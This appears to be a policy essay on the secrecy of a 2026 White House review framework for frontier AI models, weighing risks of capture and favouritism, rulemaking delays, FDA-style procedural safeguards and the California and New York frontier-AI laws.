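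So far, though, the review has mainly burdened the invited companies. A start-up whose models are nowhere near the threshold loses little by not knowing what happens above it, and open-weight developers are exempt for now. Secrecy would do the most harm if a smaller company neared the threshold or officials ended the exemption. The affected developer would then have to learn in weeks what its rivals had known for months. Investors may worry about this well before it happens, but no one has yet published evidence that a developer lost funding or customers over it.

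In a statement published in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the framework with bank regulation, where outside auditors know how regulators define violations. The comparison is fair for the framework's general terms. It is less helpful for learning how officials apply them, because bank examiners keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential.

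### Favours and punishment

Unpublished criteria can lead to capture, but they also carry the opposite danger, that officials will use them to reward friends and punish critics. Duque, summarising Semafor's reporting, writes that before the June restrictions Anthropic had opposed several of the administration's AI initiatives and annoyed officials by hiring people who had worked for President Biden. Dean Ball wondered whether the White House was waging legal warfare on the company. Axios quoted a complaint that Anthropic had not done enough to "appreciate the ideological differences" between the two sides.

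A company's politics have no bearing on whether criminals can use its model to break into computers, so any weight officials gave them was improper, however serious the bypass was. It is reasonable to suspect that officials considered Anthropic's politics, particularly after a federal court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company in its separate dispute with the Pentagon. But there is also evidence against this. Officials delayed the public launch of OpenAI's model too, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic after 19 days, while it was still suing the government. They could have kept the controls in place longer if they had wanted to punish the company.

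Favours would be harder to detect. Officials have been clearing lists of customers who may use a model early, so they could approve one developer's customers faster than another's, or hint that approval would be easier if a developer helped with something else. There is no public evidence that they have done either. If one developer got clearance in 12 days and its rival waited 30, the rival's safeguards might be worse, the first developer might have too much influence, or officials might be punishing the rival for something its chief executive said. The waiting times would be the same in all three cases, so an outsider would need to see the officials' reasons to tell which explanation was right.

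### Companies influence published rules too

Defenders of informal oversight can reply that codified rules do not protect against capture. The economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman argued in the 1970s that industries often capture regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Stigler's examples included import quotas and occupational licences, which governments had written into law.

Later research on notice and comment supports the reply. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. The result shows that a procedure open to everyone can still favour those with the resources to use it. It doesn't prove capture, because companies may send more useful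 technical information than other commenters.

Much of the influence comes even earlier, before an agency publishes its proposed rule. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 EPA standards for toxic air pollution and found that industry had far more informal contact with the agency during this period than public-interest groups did. Companies had already helped to shape the draft by the time the public could comment, so public comments show only part of the lobbying behind a rule.

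Still, these researchers had records to count, and could compare what each group had asked for with the final text. Outsiders could examine the origins of the government's 2025 AI Action Plan in a similar way, although it was a policy document and not a binding rule. AI Now Institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation* quotes the directors of a research institute critical of the industry, who claimed that "Big Tech interests" had written the plan. That accusation is not a measurement, but readers can test it by checking whether requests from industry reached the final plan. Just Security compared submissions from companies and other groups and found, for example, that Google and a Washington think tank both wanted faster visas for AI workers.

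Nobody outside the process can do the same for the frontier-model framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but neither the draft nor their comments are public. Even if the White House published the final text, readers couldn't tell which sentences the companies had asked for and which ones officials had written on their own.

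## Speed and procedural safeguards

Officials who govern AI through private talks and unpublished tests can argue that the technology moves faster than they can write rules. If so, some inconsistency and favouritism may be worth tolerating. But the argument holds only if formal rules are too slow and officials can't decide quickly without secrecy.

### How long a rule takes

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office measured how long federal agencies had spent on 16 rules. The average was just over four years from the start of work to the final text. Four SEC rules averaged just over one year, and four FDA rules averaged seven. For most of the rules, the agency spent at least as long preparing its proposal as on everything afterwards, so abolishing public comment would have left at least half of the delay for those rules.

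Studies with larger samples find shorter times. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* covered 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 and found a median of 401 days between an agency's first official notice of its plans and the final rule. About 46% took less than a year, while 40 rules took more than five years. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules took 4.4 years on average if the agency first asked for views on whether to propose a rule, twice as long as those without that step. The average for all economically significant rules was 2.4 years, according to *Public Citizen*, a Safety+Health magazine article about the study.

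Cato thinks agencies find it too easy to make rules, and Public Citizen wants stronger rules sooner, so each group's findings fit its views. Both can still be right, because a few very slow rules raise the average without moving the median. A rule on silica dust took more than 19 years. If nine other rules had taken a year each, the median for all ten would be one year and the average more than 2.8 years. Cato also starts counting later than GAO does, since agencies often work on a rule before they announce it.

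Procedure may not be the main cause of delay. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) found fairly weak evidence of a serious or widespread slowdown in one government department's rulemaking between 1950 and 1990. Political priority seems to matter a lot. Cato counted 61 major rules that agencies finished by the end of 2012 under two large 2010 laws, one on banking and one on health insurance.

Developers still release frontier models much faster than that. In 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after Mythos, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than three months after GPT-5.6. The table assumes that a developer releases an important model every three months, which is slightly slower than either company's pace that summer.

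| Rules measured | Time to a final rule | Releases by one developer in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Cato, 361 major rules | 401 days (median) | 4 |
| Public Citizen, economically significant rules | 2.4 years (average) | 10 |
| GAO, 16 rules | Just over 4 years (average) | 16 |
| GAO, the four FDA rules | 7 years (average) | 28 |

Even a determined agency could not write a rule in time to deal with one worrying model, so it needs some way to act case by case. The pace of AI is a good reason to keep technical criteria flexible, but it does little to justify leaving the procedure unwritten. A rule that names a particular hacking test may be obsolete before it takes effect, whereas a rule that gives officials 30 days to answer a developer in writing would work as well in 2030 as it would now.

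### Faster formal routes

Agencies can also issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. The agency usually has to find "good cause", meaning that waiting for comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Congress can waive the comment requirement, as it did in 2020 for rules on emergency loans to small businesses.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that, of 1,177 major rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025, agencies issued 128 without a prior proposal, including 116 interim final rules. Agencies asked for comments on 99% of the interim rules and received some on 94%. Comments probably have less influence once companies have begun to adapt and officials have committed themselves. They are still more useful than comments on the White House framework, which most developers can't read.

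The other 12 were direct final rules, which take effect on a set date unless someone sends an adverse comment, in which case the agency has to withdraw the rule. This procedure suits routine changes, and 11 of the 12 came from the Energy Department. It would rarely work for frontier AI, because at least one company or campaign group would object.

Relying on the good cause exception is legally risky because courts read it narrowly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a court decision that upheld its use for a 2003 aviation security rule, even though the rule came more than a year after the September 11 attacks. Another court blocked the pandemic mask mandate for public transport, partly because it thought the government had misused the exception. An AI agency would have a better case if it cited a specific new AI capability rather than the general speed of AI progress.

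A larger obstacle is that an agency can write binding rules only where Congress has given it the power. Mark and Scher argue that no federal agency has the authority to restrict frontier models in general, and that the Supreme Court now expects clear authorisation from Congress on questions of major economic importance. If they are right, officials rely on requests partly because they lack legal power, and faster rulemaking would not give it to them.

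Mark and Scher want Congress to create the power and to exempt the new regulator from notice and comment, review by the White House budget office, and clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which applies when an agency asks ten or more people or companies identical questions. By their count, the budget office can take 90 days to review a proposal, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final text can spend another 90 days in review. That adds up to as many as 240 days, excluding drafting. They put paperwork clearance at up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

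The paperwork exemption looks like the easiest to justify. The country has only five to ten frontier developers, so White House officials gain little by spending two months checking whether a questionnaire is too burdensome. An exemption from budget-office review would be harder to justify, because other agencies use that review to catch conflicts with their own rules. Giving up public comment altogether would be the hardest to justify. Mark and Scher are right that a regulator can't wait eight months every time a safety test changes, but Congress could let it issue interim rules and require it to answer comments within, say, six months. This would give the regulator the speed they want without losing outside criticism.

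### Written questions and agreed minutes

A regulator can give informal advice and still keep a record, as the FDA does for medical devices. Before a company applies for permission to sell a device, it can send the agency written questions in a "pre-submission" and request written feedback or a meeting (FDA, *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions*, 2025).

Suppose a company has built software that looks for strokes in brain scans. It asks the FDA whether a test on 500 scans from three hospitals would be enough, and the FDA replies that it would prefer five. The company may still use three, but its later application should explain why. The FDA does not treat its answer as a promise of approval, and it will not review the company's data in advance.

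The FDA and the device industry have negotiated a draft agreement, *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*. Under it, the FDA would answer 90% of pre-submissions in writing within 70 days, or five days before a meeting if that came sooner. The company would draft the minutes within 15 days of the meeting, and the FDA would correct them. The two sides would discuss any important disagreement by phone, and the final minutes would record either the solution or the continuing disagreement.

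The FDA also intends to keep to its advice unless the company's plans change or an important new issue arises, and a manager has to approve any departure from it. A company that thinks new feedback contradicts earlier feedback would have 60 days to ask for a supervisor's review.

Minutes and written answers like these would have left Anthropic and the White House with less to dispute in June 2026. The FDA's seventy-day response time is too long when models come out every three months, but the agency is planning for up to 5,000 pre-submissions a year. An office that handled 15 models could answer much sooner.

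It is less clear how much the procedure improves the final decisions. The FDA believes early advice can lead to better applications and shorter reviews, but this is hard to test because companies with unusual devices have more reason to seek it and would probably face longer reviews anyway.

The agency's record on deadlines is mixed. By September 2025, it had met 14 of the 15 review goals with known results for applications from fiscal year 2024, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. It missed the goal for average total time, including the time companies spend answering questions, on the most common type of application. MedTech Dive reported, from research by the investment bank BTIG, that full approvals, which high-risk devices need, took about 599 days on average in the first half of 2026, against a goal of 285. Regulators can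 evidently meet the deadlines they set themselves while companies wait much longer.

### Changes agreed in advance

The maker of an AI medical device may want to keep changing a model that officials have already examined, the same problem that ended Upstart's arrangement with the CFPB. The FDA addresses this with a predetermined change control plan, in which the company lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes guidance from August 2025 on what a plan must contain and which changes still need a fresh review.

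The stroke software's plan might allow the company to retrain it on scans from new hospitals, as long as it found at least as many strokes as before in a fixed set of test scans. Using the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan.

Few companies have used this option so far. In *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Eglovitch (2026) reported on a study in which only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan. Of those plans, 72% contained all four elements the FDA recommends. The researchers could not say why so few companies had used the option. Timing probably explains some of it, since the FDA issued its first final guidance on plans for AI devices only in December 2024.

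For a frontier model, a plan could cover a tighter safety filter or a cheaper way of running the model. It would be much less useful for a new round of training, because developers often can't predict what the model will be able to do afterwards. Developers could instead agree on a trigger for another review, such as a specified improvement on a hacking test.

### What each safeguard would cost

De Mooy proposes judging the White House framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

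1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public hear, and when?

Published criteria would reduce the advantage of companies that have met the officials, and a developer that knows the threshold would have less reason to restrict its model just in case. Developers could game the criteria, but officials can limit this by keeping the test itself secret. Officials would also have to update the criteria regularly. De Mooy warns that many risks will come from groups of AI agents working together, which a test of a single model can miss.

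The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concentrates on two gaps in the executive order, one of which is the lack of public criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This would make favouritism easier to spot. A hostile government could set up a company to fit the published criteria, so officials would still need to vet applicants.

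The other gap is that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while the government keeps the final decision. It admits that this would add time and expense, but the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. Because they depend on the government, particularly the Defense Department, they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting a department that wanted to punish a company.

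Written reasons help a developer fix the right problem and give a judge something to examine. De Mooy wants every review to end with an explanation and one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. Parrillo's interviewees worried about the work of explaining exceptions, but their agencies dealt with thousands of companies. If each explanation took 20 working days of staff time, explanations for 15 models a year would take 300 days, which is less than one and a half full-time employees work in a year.

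A time limit prevents the kind of open-ended pause that the FDIC imposed on banks' crypto plans. De Mooy would go further and let the developer release the model when the time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. But an understaffed office might then let a dangerous model through, or restrict every model on the last day to be safe.

A developer could also exploit the time limit on a review by answering questions slowly. The FDA deals with this by counting only the days when it has the application. But officials can then gain time by asking unnecessary questions, so a review of frontier models would need a second, longer limit on the total time, including days spent waiting for the developer.

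An appeal protects developers from errors and from demands that officials have no right to make. De Mooy wants appeals to go to a different government authority. They have to be quick, because a 60-day appeal is useless against a 30-day delay. Companies may also be afraid to appeal, as Parrillo found when he asked about going over an official's head. A second office could instead review every restriction that lasts longer than two weeks, so that no developer would have to complain. These reviews would need senior people with security clearances, who are scarce.

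If officials published their decisions with the secrets removed, other developers could learn from them, as companies do from no-action letters, though readers could often guess which developer was involved. Officials could wait six months, until the commercial details mattered less, but by then some of the technical lessons would be out of date. De Mooy asks at least for yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. These figures would reveal very little about any one model.

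Guidance also needs an expiry date, or companies may go on following advice that officials have forgotten. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommended in 2019 that agencies put their guidance online and mark what they have withdrawn. An expiry date goes further, because the advice lapses unless officials renew it. But companies can't plan with confidence as the date approaches, and busy officials may renew everything without reading it.

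The Conference had also recommended in 2017, drawing on Parrillo's research, that agencies give people a fair opportunity to argue for a different approach from the one in a policy statement. This makes advice less likely to become a requirement that nobody has debated. It is little burden where officials are willing to listen, but has little effect where they have already made up their minds.

Finally, officials can turn a settled practice into a rule. If they have required early access from every developer for a year, the requirement is no longer an experiment, and its opponents should be able to comment and go to court. The risk is that the rule will remain after the practice that justified it has ended. Slow rulemaking matters much less here because officials can keep using guidance while they write the rule. If the White House had begun a rulemaking on its review procedure in August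 2026, with the legal power to do so, Cato's median suggests a final rule by about September 2027.

### What the new laws settle

California and New York have written part of this into law. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations, with stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table draws on *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

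| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers write and publish their own | Similar, but more detailed |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must say whether it used one | The same |

SB 53 also makes a large developer's own framework binding, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. A company can also reduce its risk of a fine by promising less in its framework.

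Neither law sets an acceptable level of risk or requires a state official to approve a model before release, so most of the discretion stays with developers, whereas under the federal framework it lies with officials. Legislators in both states considered requiring outside audits but dropped the idea. Illinois has since included the requirement in a bill, SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved.

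These laws do little to solve the problems with the federal review, because they impose duties on developers toward the public but none on officials toward developers. SB 53 answers De Mooy's first question with a published threshold. It needs no time limit on reviews or appeal against a refusal, since California does not review models before release.

Congress could fill that gap. De Mooy mentions two bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, with the same 10²⁶ threshold as California. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. That would help Congress supervise the department, but other developers would learn from the report only if Congress passed the information on.

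The White House published its own recommendations for a federal AI law in March 2026. According to CSIS, the White House wants a light national framework that would override state AI laws it considers burdensome. If Congress enacted that framework without also regulating the federal review, developers could lose some of the few published rules they have and still be reviewed against unpublished criteria.
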